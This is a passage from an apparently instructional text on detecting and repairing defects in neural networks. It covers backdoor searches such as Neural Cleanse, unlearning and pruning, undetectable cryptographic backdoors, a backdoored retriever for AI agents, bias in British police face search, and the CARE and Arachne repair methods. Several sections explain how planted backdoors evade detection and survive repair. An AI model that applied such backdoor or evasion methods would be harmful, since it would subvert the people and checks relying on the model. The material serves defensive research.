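A defender who has only the network and some clean images can look for a small change that makes the network read every sign as a speed limit. A small square is enough if the network has a backdoor, but otherwise a large part of each picture would have to be repainted. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) uses this difference to search for backdoors.

A candidate trigger has two parts: a pattern Δ, which gives a colour for each pixel, and a mask *m*, which states how far the pattern covers each pixel, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). Stamping the trigger on an image *x* gives

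$$x'_{i,j} = (1 - m_{i,j})\,x_{i,j} + m_{i,j}\,\Delta_{i,j}.$$

For each label *t*, the search looks for the smallest trigger that sends all the clean images to that label:

$$\min_{m,\Delta}\ \sum_{x} \ell\big(t, f(x')\big) + \lambda\,|m|.$$

Here *f* is the network and ℓ is the loss, which is high when the network's answer is far from *t*. The size |*m*| is the sum of the mask's values, roughly the number of pixels covered. The number λ sets how much size counts, and the program adjusts it so that the trigger still works on more than 99% of the images. The method is the same as in training, except that the weights stay fixed and the trigger changes.

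The search runs once per label and produces a list of sizes. To decide whether one is abnormally small, Wang and colleagues take the median size and then the median distance from it, called the median absolute deviation (MAD). The anomaly index of a label with trigger size *s* is

$$\frac{|s - \text{median}|}{1.4826 \times \text{MAD}}.$$

The constant puts the index on the scale of standard deviations when the sizes follow a bell curve. They flag any label with an index above 2 whose trigger is smaller than the median. Suppose seven labels have triggers of 15, 80, 90, 100, 105, 110 and 125 pixels. The median is 100 and the MAD is 10, so the first label has an index of 85/14.8, or about 5.7, and the second has an index of about 1.3. Medians work well here because the planted label barely shifts them, whereas it would inflate an ordinary standard deviation.

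All six backdoored networks in the original tests had an index above 3, while their counterparts without backdoors all stayed below 2. One of the six recognised 43 kinds of German traffic sign, and its trigger was a white square of 16 pixels. The search reconstructed a square with a size of 14.7 in the same corner as the trigger.

The test sometimes raises false alarms. On the backdoored network that recognised 1,283 faces, it flagged 23 harmless labels as well as the backdoor's target label. On one of the two networks that recognised 2,622 faces, it flagged only the target label.

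Wang and colleagues also showed how to evade the test. On the traffic signs, the test failed when the trigger was larger than 14 by 14 pixels (about a fifth of the image) or when more than eight of the 43 labels had their own backdoors, because the planted triggers then no longer stood out. An attacker can also make a trigger work on only one kind of sign. To find such a trigger, the defender has to search every pair of labels, which takes 1,806 searches instead of 43.

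### Removing it

After reconstructing the trigger, Wang and colleagues tried two repairs. Pruning compares each neuron's output with and without the trigger, and permanently sets the outputs that differ most to zero. Unlearning fine-tunes the network on a small sample of clean images, a fifth of which have the reconstructed trigger added but keep their correct labels, so the network learns to ignore the trigger.

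These are their results for the German signs. Attack success is the share of triggered images that get the attacker's label, the same measure Sun and colleagues use for CARE.

| Treatment | Attack success | Accuracy on clean signs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.4% | 96.5% |
| Pruning 30% of the neurons in the second-to-last layer | near 0% | about 91.5% |
| Unlearning with the reconstructed trigger | 0.14% | 92.9% |
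| Fine-tuning on clean images only | 95.7% | 92.0% |

Fine-tuning on clean images barely affected the backdoor because those images lack the trigger, which is also why clean test images do not reveal it. Unlearning worked, but it lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points, so the negative flip rate was at least 3.6%. On a test set of 12,600 images, the network misclassified at least 450 signs that it had classified correctly before.

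The top 1% of neurons were enough to trigger the backdoor, but Wang and colleagues had to prune nearly 30% to disable it, because other neurons could trigger it in their place. Pruning an earlier layer instead lowered accuracy by less than 0.8 percentage points on all four networks with BadNets-style backdoors.

A more worrying result came from a face-recognition network that other researchers had backdoored by a different method. After pruning, the reconstructed trigger worked on only 10.1% of images, but the attacker's real trigger still worked on 87.3%. A defender knows only the reconstructed trigger, and would have concluded that the repair had mostly succeeded. (Unlearning did better, cutting the real trigger's success to 3.7%.)

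Sometimes a defender discovers the real trigger after the network is deployed. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Network Defects by Preimage Synthesis*, consider a defender who has caught a network misreading a stop sign with a sticker on it. That image is a counterexample, and a repair can aim for the property that "stop" scores highest on it. This property covers only one photograph, so the defender still has to check other signs with the same sticker.

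### Whether removal lasts

A low attack success rate after a repair does not guarantee that the backdoor is gone. *Neural Cleanse* and its successors measure whether a known trigger still works, but an attacker can try other ways to activate the backdoor. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) describes recent studies in which "purified" networks kept traces of the backdoor. Attackers reactivated it with changes calculated for each input, and they only needed to query the network.

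Further training can also restore a backdoor. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) reports a test on LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that handles images and text. After two existing pruning repairs, 50 new poisoned samples were enough to restore a high attack success rate. The paper's own method, which removes the directions in the weights that the backdoor relies on, resisted further poisoning for longer. Any model will learn a backdoor from enough poisoned samples, so the speed of relapse matters more than whether it occurs. The fast relapse here suggests that pruning had suppressed the backdoor without removing it.

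How well a repair works also depends on who planted the backdoor. *TARE* (2026) applied the same fine-tuning defence to two sets of backdoored networks. Average attack success fell to 1.5% on the networks that came with a standard benchmark, but was still 36.9% on the paper's own networks. Pruning one late layer and then fine-tuning had succeeded in 18 of 32 runs, but in none under more realistic assumptions about the defender. An engineer therefore can't assume that a published success rate will hold for a network with an unknown backdoor.

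*TARE* also reports a more encouraging result on side effects. In one comparison, the defence lowered the accuracy of a never-poisoned twin of the network by 2.3 points, and the poisoned network lost hardly any more. In that case, the regressions came from the defence itself, not from the loss of the backdoor. *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* (2026) argues for comparing accuracy on each class before and after repair, because overall accuracy can remain stable while accuracy on, say, speed-limit signs falls seriously.

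Defences designed for images may fail altogether elsewhere. *Backdoor in the Loop* (2026) planted a backdoor in a retriever, the network that finds documents for an AI agent's searches. Fine-tuning on 27,500 clean samples did not remove it, with or without pruning first. The paper also tried overwriting, in which the defender plants a second backdoor and then unlearns it, hoping to remove the first as well. This completely removed the defender's backdoor but not the attacker's.

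### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that no search for triggers can catch them all, provided that standard assumptions of cryptography hold. In their example, the attacker is a company that trains a loan classifier for a bank, then sells applicants tiny changes to their details that guarantee approval.

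Their first construction uses digital signatures, which are produced with a secret key and checked with a public one. The company builds into the network a signature checker that reads the least significant digits of an application as a signature on the rest. If the signature is valid, the checker controls the decision. A random application has practically no chance of carrying a valid signature, so testing will practically never trigger the backdoor. Even a defender who has the weights can't construct a triggering input without forging a signature. The defender might notice the checker, since Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to disguise it. Fine-tuning may not remove the backdoor, because they also show how to modify any network so that gradient descent, the usual training method, leaves the network unchanged.

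The second construction withstands inspection of the weights, but it applies to a simpler kind of network with one hidden layer:

$$h(x) = \operatorname{sign}\Big(\sum_i w_i \cos\big(2\pi(g_i \cdot x + b_i)\big)\Big).$$

In honest training, the first-layer weights *g* are random numbers and only the *w* are learned. The attacker instead draws each *g* so that adding a secret vector *k* to the input changes *g · x* by roughly a whole number plus one half. This shifts every cosine by about half a cycle, which reverses its sign, so the sum changes sign and the decision flips. A detector would have to solve a lattice problem that modern cryptography assumes to be infeasible to tell these *g* from honest random numbers. The attacker can use honest data and the agreed training algorithm, and tamper only with the random numbers.

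Therefore, no efficient scanner can certify every network from an untrusted supplier as free of backdoors. Robustness tests have the same limit, because a network with a planted weakness at every input can look identical to one with none.

The theorem does not imply that most backdoors are undetectable. Its result for backdoors that withstand inspection covers only networks with a single hidden layer, and whether such a backdoor would survive further training is an open question. The theorem neither implies nor follows from Wurm's result on how hard triggers are to find in the worst case. A customer can prevent this particular attack by supplying the random numbers and demanding proof that the supplier used them.

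Poisoning the training data probably gives an attacker less power than controlling the whole training process. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who can convey the rule for what counts as a trigger only through the labels of poisoned examples. If the attack succeeds, the network has learned the rule from those examples, so a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and obtain a network that recognises triggers. Attackers can't use this method to plant a rule that is too hard to learn from examples. However, the defender must first collect labelled examples of triggered inputs, and the result covers reconstructing the rule, not detecting or removing the backdoor.

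### Repair without detection

A defender can protect a network against a backdoor without knowing whether it has one. One method is smoothing, which runs the network on several copies of the input, each with different random noise added, and averages the answers. Smoothing works only if the noise is strong enough to disrupt the trigger, and an attacker who knows the amount of noise can design a trigger to withstand it.

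*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes a more reliable method for some tasks and illustrates it with a program that adds numbers modulo *n* but is wrong on a random 15% of inputs. To find *x* + *y*, the defender picks a random number *u*, uses the program to compute *x* + *u* and *y* − *u*, and then uses it again to add the two results. The *u* cancels out. If the three errors are independent, one attempt is right at least 61% of the time (0.85³), and repeating it with fresh values of *u* and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely. An attacker who has corrupted the answer for one particular *x* and *y* gains nothing, because the defender never runs the program directly on that pair.

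The trick needs a task whose answers are related in a known way. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that it works when the true answers are close to a linear function, a polynomial or certain simple logical rules, such as shallow decision trees. Classifying traffic signs has no known structure of this kind.

For traffic signs, the nearest equivalent is to unlearn the reconstructed trigger for every label, whether or not the label looks suspicious. Wang and colleagues did this to a network with backdoors in all 43 labels, and average attack success fell to 2.8%. Their outlier test could not have flagged these backdoors. Unlearning works only if the search finds each trigger, so it does not protect against a trigger that requires a forged signature.

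## A police face-search system with unequal error rates

One input is enough to demonstrate a forbidden turn in an ACAS Xu network or a backdoor in a sign classifier. But every face-search system sometimes picks out the wrong person, so an unjust impact becomes visible only when someone compares how often this happens to different groups. The software that British police use to search the Police National Database is a well-documented example.

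An officer submits a picture of an unknown suspect, perhaps from CCTV or a doorbell camera, as a probe image. The software compares it with about 19 million custody photographs, scores each one for similarity, and returns the best matches above a threshold. Software of this kind generally uses a neural network to turn each face into a list of numbers, so that photographs of the same person produce similar lists. A trained operator then looks through the candidates, and an investigating officer reviews any that the operator confirms. Police run around 25,000 searches a month, according to *Summary* (2025), a statement from the Home Office, the interior ministry that supplies the system.

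### What the laboratory measured

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports a test that the Home Office commissioned. The laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, tested Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID 5.5, the version in police use. It photographed 401 volunteers (actors, extras and police cadets) and searched for them among about 180,000 real custody images. These included roughly 30,000 images for each sex in each of three ethnic groups (Asian, Black and white).

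In 3,513 searches, the database contained another photograph of the volunteer. With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in all but three of them, so on good photographs it hardly ever fails to recognise someone. The trouble comes when the person is absent, because some stranger's photograph always has the highest score. The threshold is there to reject that stranger. The laboratory ran 3,914 searches of this kind and calculated the false-positive identification rate, the share that returned at least one candidate. All figures are percentages:

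| Threshold | 0.7 | 0.75 | 0.8 | 0.85 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 32.6 | 13.1 | 2.7 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Women | 41.7 | 18.7 | 3.8 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Men | 23.2 | 7.3 | 1.5 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Asian | 43.7 | 18.6 | 4.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Black | 51.0 | 23.7 | 5.5 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| White | 11.6 | 2.4 | 0.04 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Asian women | 48.0 | 20.9 | 3.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Asian men | 38.6 | 15.8 | 5.3 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
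| Black women | 71.6 | 38.5 | 9.9 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| Black men | 26.8 | 6.2 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| White women | 14.9 | 3.2 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| White men | 8.4 | 1.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

At 0.8, Black women have by far the highest rate, while Black men's rate is close to white people's, a difference that an audit by ethnicity alone would not have shown.

Press reports say that false matches are almost 100 times as common for Black women as for white women (9.9% against 0.1%). The difference is real, but the ratio is very imprecise. The white rate of 0.04% has a standard error of 0.04%, as would happen if only one volunteer were affected. The ratio also depends heavily on the threshold. At a threshold of 0.7, the ratio is only about 5, but the gap is 57 percentage points instead of 10.

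Raising the threshold to 0.9 eliminated false matches in the test but introduced a different inequality. When the right person was in the database, the software returned them in 97.9% of searches for Asian people, 91.3% for white people and 86.9% for Black people. At 0.85, those figures were 99.2%, 96.9% and 96.8%, and the differences in false matches between groups were not statistically significant. A threshold of 0.85 looks like a good compromise for these photographs.

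### Who gets the false matches

A false match harms the stranger in the database, who may become a suspect. That stranger usually belongs to the same demographic group as the person in the probe image, so the harm also depends on whom the police search for. The laboratory reweighted its results at 0.7 to match the mix of people arrested between 2020 and 2022. White men made up 69% of those arrests but only 29% of the wrong top candidates. The shares were 7% and 27% for Asian men, and 1% and 9% for Black women. With equal numbers of searches for each group, Black women would have made up 37% of the wrong top candidates. The laboratory concludes that whom the police search for can matter more than the algorithm's bias.

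The test's error rates may not hold in police work. CCTV pictures are often much worse than the volunteers' photographs, and the real database is about 100 times as large as the test one, which creates many more chances for a lookalike to score above the threshold. The real database also has a different demographic mix. If it resembles the arrest figures, it holds about 190,000 images of Black women, six times as many as the test database, and 13 million of white men, more than 400 times as many. That would raise the error rate far more for white men than for Black women, so the ratio between groups could be considerably smaller in police use.

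### A higher threshold, briefly

The policing minister, Jones (2026), told Parliament in a written answer, *Police*, that the Home Office received the laboratory's first findings in March 2024. Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, use documents from the National Police Chiefs' Council to show that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024. The council then ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the disparity, but reversed the order the following month after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. The higher threshold had cut the share of searches that produced a potential match from 56% to 14%.

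(The dates are slightly uncertain. Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*, which summarises a later inspection, has the council announcing the change and reversing it in the same month, November 2024.)

In its documents, the council acknowledges the reduction in bias but describes a "significant negative impact on operational effectiveness". In another written answer, in March 2026, Jones said that one chief constable sets the threshold for all forces, balancing fairness against the need to find true matches. Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's use of facial recognition, told Wilding and Boffey that the reversal raises the question of whether the technology is useful only to those who accept its biases. He added that false matches waste police time.

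The drop from 56% to 14% doesn't settle this argument, because a "potential match" may be the right person or a stranger. In the laboratory, raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 lost only 7% of the true matches. The police probably lost more, since true matches score lower on poor images, but some of the missing leads must have been false. To find out how many, the council could have sampled the searches that no longer returned anyone and checked whether the earlier candidates were the right people. Without such a check, the forces couldn't tell how many good leads they had lost.

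The Home Office and the council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold is in use now. The Home Office says that at the police setting, the software returns the right person, if present, in over 99% of searches. In the laboratory's results, that corresponds to a threshold of about 0.8 or lower, where the disparities are clear. The official statement describes the disparities as arising "in a limited set of circumstances".

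### The human check

The government's main defence is that the software does not make the decisions. Two people review each match, and police must treat it as intelligence and find other evidence before acting. In repair terms, these checks are a guard, which leaves the defect in place and relies on reviewers to catch its effects. That is difficult because a stranger who scores above the threshold is likely to look like the suspect.

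Forces had reported no wrongful arrests from database searches by November 2025, according to documents that Wilding and Boffey saw. At least one wrongful arrest has involved face-search software. The New Statesman's *Who polices policing AI?* (2026) describes how police arrested Alvi Choudhury at home in Southampton after Thames Valley Police's software matched him to footage of a burglary 100 miles away, in a city he said he had never visited. His case may not involve the Cognitec software, because some forces run their own systems on local databases.

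The government asked the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, to examine the safeguards. Its findings, published in November 2026, suggest they are unreliable. Biometric Update reports that investigators did not always corroborate a match before acting on it, and that about a third of officers were wrong or unsure about whether a match counts as evidence of identification. Inspectors could not be certain whether the bias had contributed to any wrongful arrests. In *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight*, HMICFRS credits the police with steps to address the bias but calls for more to reduce the risk of wrongful arrest. The campaign group Big Brother Watch wants police to stop using the software at biased settings.

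Outsiders also had little chance to check the system. The ICO, the data-protection regulator, learned of the bias only in late November 2025, about 20 months after the Home Office did. It called this disappointing in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025).

### The replacement

The Home Office's long-term remedy is a new algorithm from another company, Idemia, which the laboratory also tested. Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan* reports that, for every group, the algorithm found the right person every time and never returned a stranger at thresholds from 3,052 to 3,981 on Idemia's own scale. The Cognitec software also avoided false matches at a threshold of 0.9, but it missed 8% of the true ones. If Idemia's result holds up in service, the police will no longer have to accept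 more missed matches to avoid false ones.

A system can score perfectly on a test and still have a nonzero error rate. The Cognitec test included 60 Black women, with about ten searches each. After 600 independent searches without a false match, the true rate could still be 0.5%, and the uncertainty is greater here because repeated searches for the same 60 faces are not independent. An Idemia test of similar size would leave similar uncertainty, and blurred images and a larger database would add to it. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) nevertheless describes the new algorithm as proven to be "without bias". This is a stronger claim than the earlier official wording, which said that the algorithm can run at settings with no statistically significant bias.

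Even the earlier wording left a gap. In a letter to the Home Secretary, *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026), the Joint Committee on Human Rights asked whether police would have to use those settings or could choose others. The question was reasonable after the events of 2024.

In November 2026 the Home Office said forces could start rolling out the new algorithm in 2027. It also promised a law on police facial recognition, a requirement for independent bias testing, and a watchdog that could seek a court injunction against forces that break the rules. The Cognitec software remains in use more than two and a half years after the first findings.

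### Two meanings of fairness

To repair an unjust network, an engineer needs a property to aim for, and there are several candidates. Write *Y* for the truth (1 if the person is in the database, say), *D* for the system's decision (1 if it returns a match) and *A* for a person's group. Group fairness requires equal rates across groups. Applied to errors, it means that for any two groups *a* and *b*,

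$$P(D=1 \mid Y=y, A=a) = P(D=1 \mid Y=y, A=b), \qquad y = 0, 1.$$

With *y* = 0 this compares false-positive rates, and with *y* = 1 it compares true-positive rates. A simpler version leaves out the true answer and compares how often each group gets a given decision, *P*(*D* = 1 | *A*). Sun and colleagues used this version to test CARE.

Individual fairness requires the same decision when only a protected attribute, such as sex or ethnicity, changes. If *x* stands for everything else about a person, a network *N* must satisfy

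$$N(x, a) = N(x, a') \quad \text{for all } x, a, a'.$$

A bank can check this for a loan application by changing the applicant's sex and running the network again. A photograph has no entry for ethnicity that anyone could change without altering the rest of the face, so the definition is of little use for face search.

A system can satisfy one definition of fairness and violate the other. Suppose a bank approves everyone who earns over £30,000. The rule is individually fair because it ignores sex, but if fewer women than men earn that much, the bank approves fewer women. Conversely, police could bring false-match rates closer together by setting different thresholds for different ethnic groups. In the test, a threshold of 0.75 gave false-match rates of 2.4% for white people and 23.7% for Black people. Raising the threshold to 0.85 for Black people alone would reduce their rate to 0.6%, but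 a score of 0.8 would then produce a match for a white suspect and none for a Black one, purely because of ethnicity.

### Why equal error rates can mean unequal reliability

Group fairness can also conflict with itself. An officer looking at a match wants to know its predictive value, the share of matches that are correct. Imagine 1,000 searches for each of two groups, with the same error rates but different base rates, meaning that more of the people in group A are in the database:

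| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Person in the database | 500 | 100 |
| Correct matches (90% of these) | 450 | 90 |
| Person not in the database | 500 | 900 |
| False matches (10% of these) | 50 | 90 |
| Predictive value | 450/500 = 90% | 90/180 = 50% |

The software has the same error rates for both groups, but its matches are correct 90% of the time for group A and only 50% of the time for group B. The software could make only 10 false matches in group B, alongside the same 90 correct ones, if the predictive value there were also to be 90%. Its false-positive rate would then be 1.1% for group B and 10% for group A.

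No adjustment avoids this. Chouldechova (2017), who was studying scores that predict whether defendants will reoffend, derived the general relation. For a group with base rate *p*, false-positive rate FPR, true-positive rate TPR and predictive value PPV,

$$\mathrm{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \frac{1-\mathrm{PPV}}{\mathrm{PPV}} \cdot \mathrm{TPR}.$$

If two groups have the same PPV and TPR but different values of *p*, their false-positive rates must differ, unless the system produces no false positives, in which case PPV is 1 and both rates are zero. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a similar result for risk scores. If a score of 70% means a 70% chance in every group, and people with the same outcome get the same average score in every group, then either the base rates are equal or the predictions are perfect.

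This result does not justify the police software's unequal error rates. A false-positive rate counts only searches for people who are absent from the database, so a difference in base rates cannot explain why it was 9.9% for Black women and 0.1% for white women. The conflict also disappears if the false positives do, so a more accurate algorithm is a better remedy here than a trade-off. Near-perfect accuracy is unrealistic for predictions about reoffending or unpaid loans, so somebody has to decide which kind of equality matters more before a repair can start.

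### Threshold, data or weights

Changing the threshold is the quickest repair. It needs no training and no access to the weights, and its effects are easy to predict from a table of test results. But it does not change the scores, so it can only trade one kind of error for another. It is also easy to undo, and the police changed the threshold and reversed the change within weeks.

Better training data could improve the scores themselves. If the developers had too few photographs of Black women, they could add more and retrain. The laboratory measured only the software's outputs, so its results do not show whether such a shortage was the cause. The police bought the software and could not retrain it, but they could have asked for a newer version. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* notes that version 5.5 dates from 2020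 and that Cognitec had reached 5.9. The laboratory did not test 5.9, so it is unclear how much an upgrade would have helped.

Sometimes the labels are at fault. Face recognition labels are usually reliable, because who appears in a photograph is a matter of fact. But a network that predicts crime may learn from arrest records, which partly reflect where the police were looking. Equal error rates measured against those records would preserve the injustice in them, and adding more of the same records would not help.

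The remaining option is to change the weights directly. PROF, which Ma and colleagues published in May 2026, does this for individual fairness. It calculates bounds on the network's output over a whole set of people who differ only in protected attributes. If the bounds show that all of these people get the same decision, they amount to a proof, much like those for ACAS Xu. If they don't, the repair has to change the weights until they do.

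An invented lender with a single ReLU shows the idea. Its score is

$$s = \mathrm{ReLU}(x + 2a) - 3,$$

where *x* summarises an applicant's finances and *a* is 0 for women and 1 for men. It approves anyone with a score above zero. For *x* = 2, the score lies between −1 (a woman) and 1 (a man), so the decision depends on sex. Cutting the weight on *a* from 2 to 0.5 narrows the range to between −1 and −0.5. Both applicants now get a refusal, and the repair is proved for that pair.

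The repair does not work for every applicant. At *x* = 2.8, the repaired lender still refuses the woman (−0.2) and approves the man (0.3). Although the repair used only one pair of applicants, it reduced the range in which sex decides the outcome by three quarters, from 1 < *x* ≤ 3 to 2.5 < *x* ≤ 3.

Ma and colleagues call this carrying over "generalisation", and report that it reached up to 95.93% on full datasets and 93.16% on the whole input space. The first figure measures how far fair treatment extends from the individuals used for the repair to the other people in the dataset, and the second how far it extends to any combination of attributes the network could receive, including many that describe no real person. These are measured success rates, so they do not extend the proof to every individual they cover.

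Neither percentage measures group fairness. If the weight on *a* is set to zero, the invented lender treats both applicants in every similar pair alike, approving anyone with *x* above 3. But if 60% of men and 30% of women have *x* above 3, men are still twice as likely to get a loan. An engineer who wants to change that has to measure each group's approval rate separately. Engineers should also measure these rates after repairing any other defect, because new weights can shift them.

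## One search-based repair method tried on all three kinds of defect

Raising a threshold can help a face-search system but does nothing for an ACAS Xu network, and unlearning a trigger does not even out loan approvals. CARE (short for causality-based repair), which Sun and colleagues published in 2022, is an early attempt at a single procedure for unfairness, backdoors and safety violations. It requires only a number that measures how badly the network misbehaves. The procedure has five steps:

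1. Test the network against the property, and stop if it passes.
2. Measure how strongly each hidden neuron affects the defect.
3. Keep the 10% of neurons with the strongest effect.
4. Search for better weights for those neurons. The search ends when a candidate satisfies the property, when ten rounds in a row bring no improvement, or after 100 rounds.
5. Test the result again. If accuracy has dropped by more than 3 percentage points, the repair counts as a failure, and the engineer has to try again with more emphasis on accuracy.

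Steps 2 and 3 localise the fault. Without them, the search would have to adjust every weight at once, which is slow even for a fairly small network.

### Measuring a neuron's effect

To measure the effect of a neuron *x*, CARE holds its output at a chosen value β whatever the input, runs the network on many sampled inputs, and averages the defect *y*:

$$ACE^{\,y}_{do(x=\beta)} = \mathbb{E}\,[\,y \mid do(x=\beta)\,]$$

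ACE stands for average causal effect, and 𝔼 for the average. The "do" means that the experimenter sets the neuron's value instead of observing it. A neuron might be active whenever the network misbehaves only because another neuron causes both the activity and the misbehavior. Setting the neuron's value distinguishes this case from one where the neuron itself causes the misbehavior.

For a backdoor, *y* is the score of the attacker's label. For fairness, it is the difference in score between two people who differ only in a protected attribute, and for safety, it is the score of the output the property requires.

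In the earlier stop-sign example, a hidden neuron adds 10 to the "speed limit" score when it detects the yellow square. If CARE holds that neuron at its active value on clean stop signs, the score rises from 2 to 12. Holding most other neurons at a fixed value changes the score much less, so the trigger neuron ranks near the top.

Unfairness is trickier. Suppose the earlier lender's score is instead ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(2*a*) − 3, so that finances (*x*) and sex (*a*, 0 for women and 1 for men) feed separate neurons. A man and a woman with the same finances get scores that differ by 2. Holding the first neuron at any value leaves that difference at 2, while holding the second removes it. The second neuron causes the unfairness, yet the average unfairness is lower when it is held. To rank the two correctly, an engineer has to compare each average with the unfairness when neither neuron is held,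 a step the published formula leaves out.

### Searching for new weights

CARE then uses particle swarm optimisation, a search method modelled on flocks of birds. Each of 20 "particles" is a complete set of trial weights for the chosen neurons. In every round, a particle with weights *w* and velocity *v* moves towards the best set it has found so far (*p*) and the best set that any particle has found (*g*):

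$$v \leftarrow 0.8\,v + r_1(p - w) + r_2(g - w), \qquad w \leftarrow w + v$$

The numbers *r*₁ and *r*₂ are random, between 0 and 0.41. Suppose a particle has a weight of 1.5 and a velocity of −0.2. Its own best value is 1.2, the swarm's best is 0.5, *r*₁ is 0.2 and *r*₂ is 0.3. The new velocity is −0.16 − 0.06 − 0.30 = −0.52, so the weight becomes 0.98.

(Sun and colleagues describe every particle as starting at the original weights with zero velocity. Taken literally, none of them would ever move, so the program presumably scatters them a little.)

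The best set of weights is the one with the lowest value of

$$\text{fitness} = (1-\alpha)\,UB + \alpha\,(1 - \text{accuracy}).$$

*UB*, the undesirable behaviour, is the share of sampled inputs on which the network misbehaves. The engineer sets α, between 0 and 1, to control how much accuracy matters. For example, at α = 0.8, a candidate that misbehaves on 10% of inputs with 88% accuracy would score 0.116, and one that misbehaves on 2% with 85% accuracy would score 0.124. Lower scores are better, so the search ranks the first candidate higher. At α = 0.2 the scores are 0.104 and 0.046, and the ranking reverses.

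### An income predictor, before and after

Sun and colleagues illustrate the method with a network of 139 neurons that uses census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They required the shares of favourable predictions for women and men to differ by no more than 1 percentage point, but the network's gap was 1.30 points.

Measuring all the hidden neurons took two minutes. A few stood out, and CARE selected 13 to adjust. With α at 0.8, the search stopped after 17 rounds. The gap had narrowed to 0.7 points, and accuracy had fallen from 0.88 to 0.86.

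Repair cut the difference in favourable predictions between women and men from 13 per 1,000 to 7, but the network also made about 20 more wrong predictions per 1,000 people. Narrowing such a small gap does not justify that loss of accuracy, although Sun and colleagues chose the 1% limit on the gap for illustration and say it is probably too strict for real use.

The search targeted individual fairness, whereas the final test measures group fairness. The group gap also shrank in this case, but the method does not guarantee that it will.

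### Results on nine networks

The experiments covered nine networks and twelve repairs. In the table, the fairness defect is the gap between groups in percentage points, the backdoor defect is the attack success rate, and the ACAS Xu defect is the share of 10,000 sampled counterexamples that still violate the property.

| Network and property | Defect before | Defect after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
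|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, race | 4.31 | 1.19 | 88% | 85% |
| Income, age | 3.31 | 2.30 | 88% | 86% |
| Income, sex | 1.30 | 0.70 | 88% | 86% |
| Credit, age | 6.59 | 0.05 | 100% | 100% |
| Credit, sex | 5.24 | 3.74 | 100% | 100% |
| Bank marketing, age | 5.44 | 0.28 | 92% | 91% |
| Traffic signs, backdoor | 98.1% | 0% | 96.6% | 96.5% |
| Handwritten digits, backdoor | 98.7% | under 1% | 99.1% | 98.7% |
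| Clothing, backdoor | 99.8% | 0.07% | 91.4% | 92.0% |
| ACAS Xu, property 8 | 100% | 0.65% | – | – |
| ACAS Xu, property 2 | 100% | 0% | – | – |
| ACAS Xu, property 7 | 100% | 0.01% | – | – |

Sun and colleagues conclude that CARE repaired every network. On fairness this is generous. The gaps shrank by 61.9% on average, but only three of the six reached the 1% target. By the 5% limit that they call realistic, all six pass after repair, but the three income cases passed before it too. (The credit network's perfect accuracy suggests that they measured it on applicants the network had already seen in training.)

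The backdoor results look better, but they depend on a trigger that Sun and colleagues reconstructed with the *Neural Cleanse* method. They applied this trigger to the test images both to guide the search and to measure success. They don't report how often the attacker's real trigger still worked. The two triggers' success rates can differ greatly, as they did after pruning in the face-recognition network.

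On ACAS Xu, about 65 of the 10,000 counterexamples to property 8 still violated it after repair. The repair for property 2 left no violations in the sample tested, but a verifier could have settled whether the property held everywhere. For each property, Sun and colleagues also checked 10,000 inputs that had satisfied it before repair and found no new violations, but this test would not detect a change from one compliant advisory to another.

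All of these networks are small by current standards; the largest has about 108,000 neurons. On the image networks, CARE adjusted only the fully connected layers near the output. Sun and colleagues chose α separately for each repair, from 0.1 to 0.8, after seeing how the results varied with it, which probably makes the method look better than it is.

CARE outperformed a rival method, NNrepair, on NNrepair's own test networks. *NNrepair* (Usman, Gopinath and colleagues, 2021) looks for neurons that are on when they are normally off for the correct label, or the reverse, and then calculates small weight changes within one layer. On two backdoored image classifiers, NNrepair cut attack success by 19.3% and lowered accuracy by 5.9 points, while CARE cut attack success by 99.9% and lowered accuracy by 1.5 points. *A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches* (2025) later re-evaluated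 CARE alongside fifteen other methods.

### Counting what a repair breaks

Before CARE, *Search Based Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sohn, Kang and Yoo, 2019) used a particle swarm to search for weights in a method called Arachne, which corrects wrong classifications by changing only the weights leading into the output layer. Arachne scores each weight by how much a small change in it would alter the loss on the failing inputs and by how large a signal passes through it. It selects a weight only if no other weight beats it on both scores. A typical repair adjusts about five weights.

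Arachne's experiments include a count that CARE's lack: how many individual decisions improved and how many got worse. In one test, Sohn and colleagues repaired an image classifier that often mistook cats for dogs, then did the same by retraining it on the same few images. These are the average results on 10,000 new images:

| | Corrected | Broken | Negative flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arachne | 106 | 98 | 1.0% |
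| Retraining | 549 | 452 | 4.5% |

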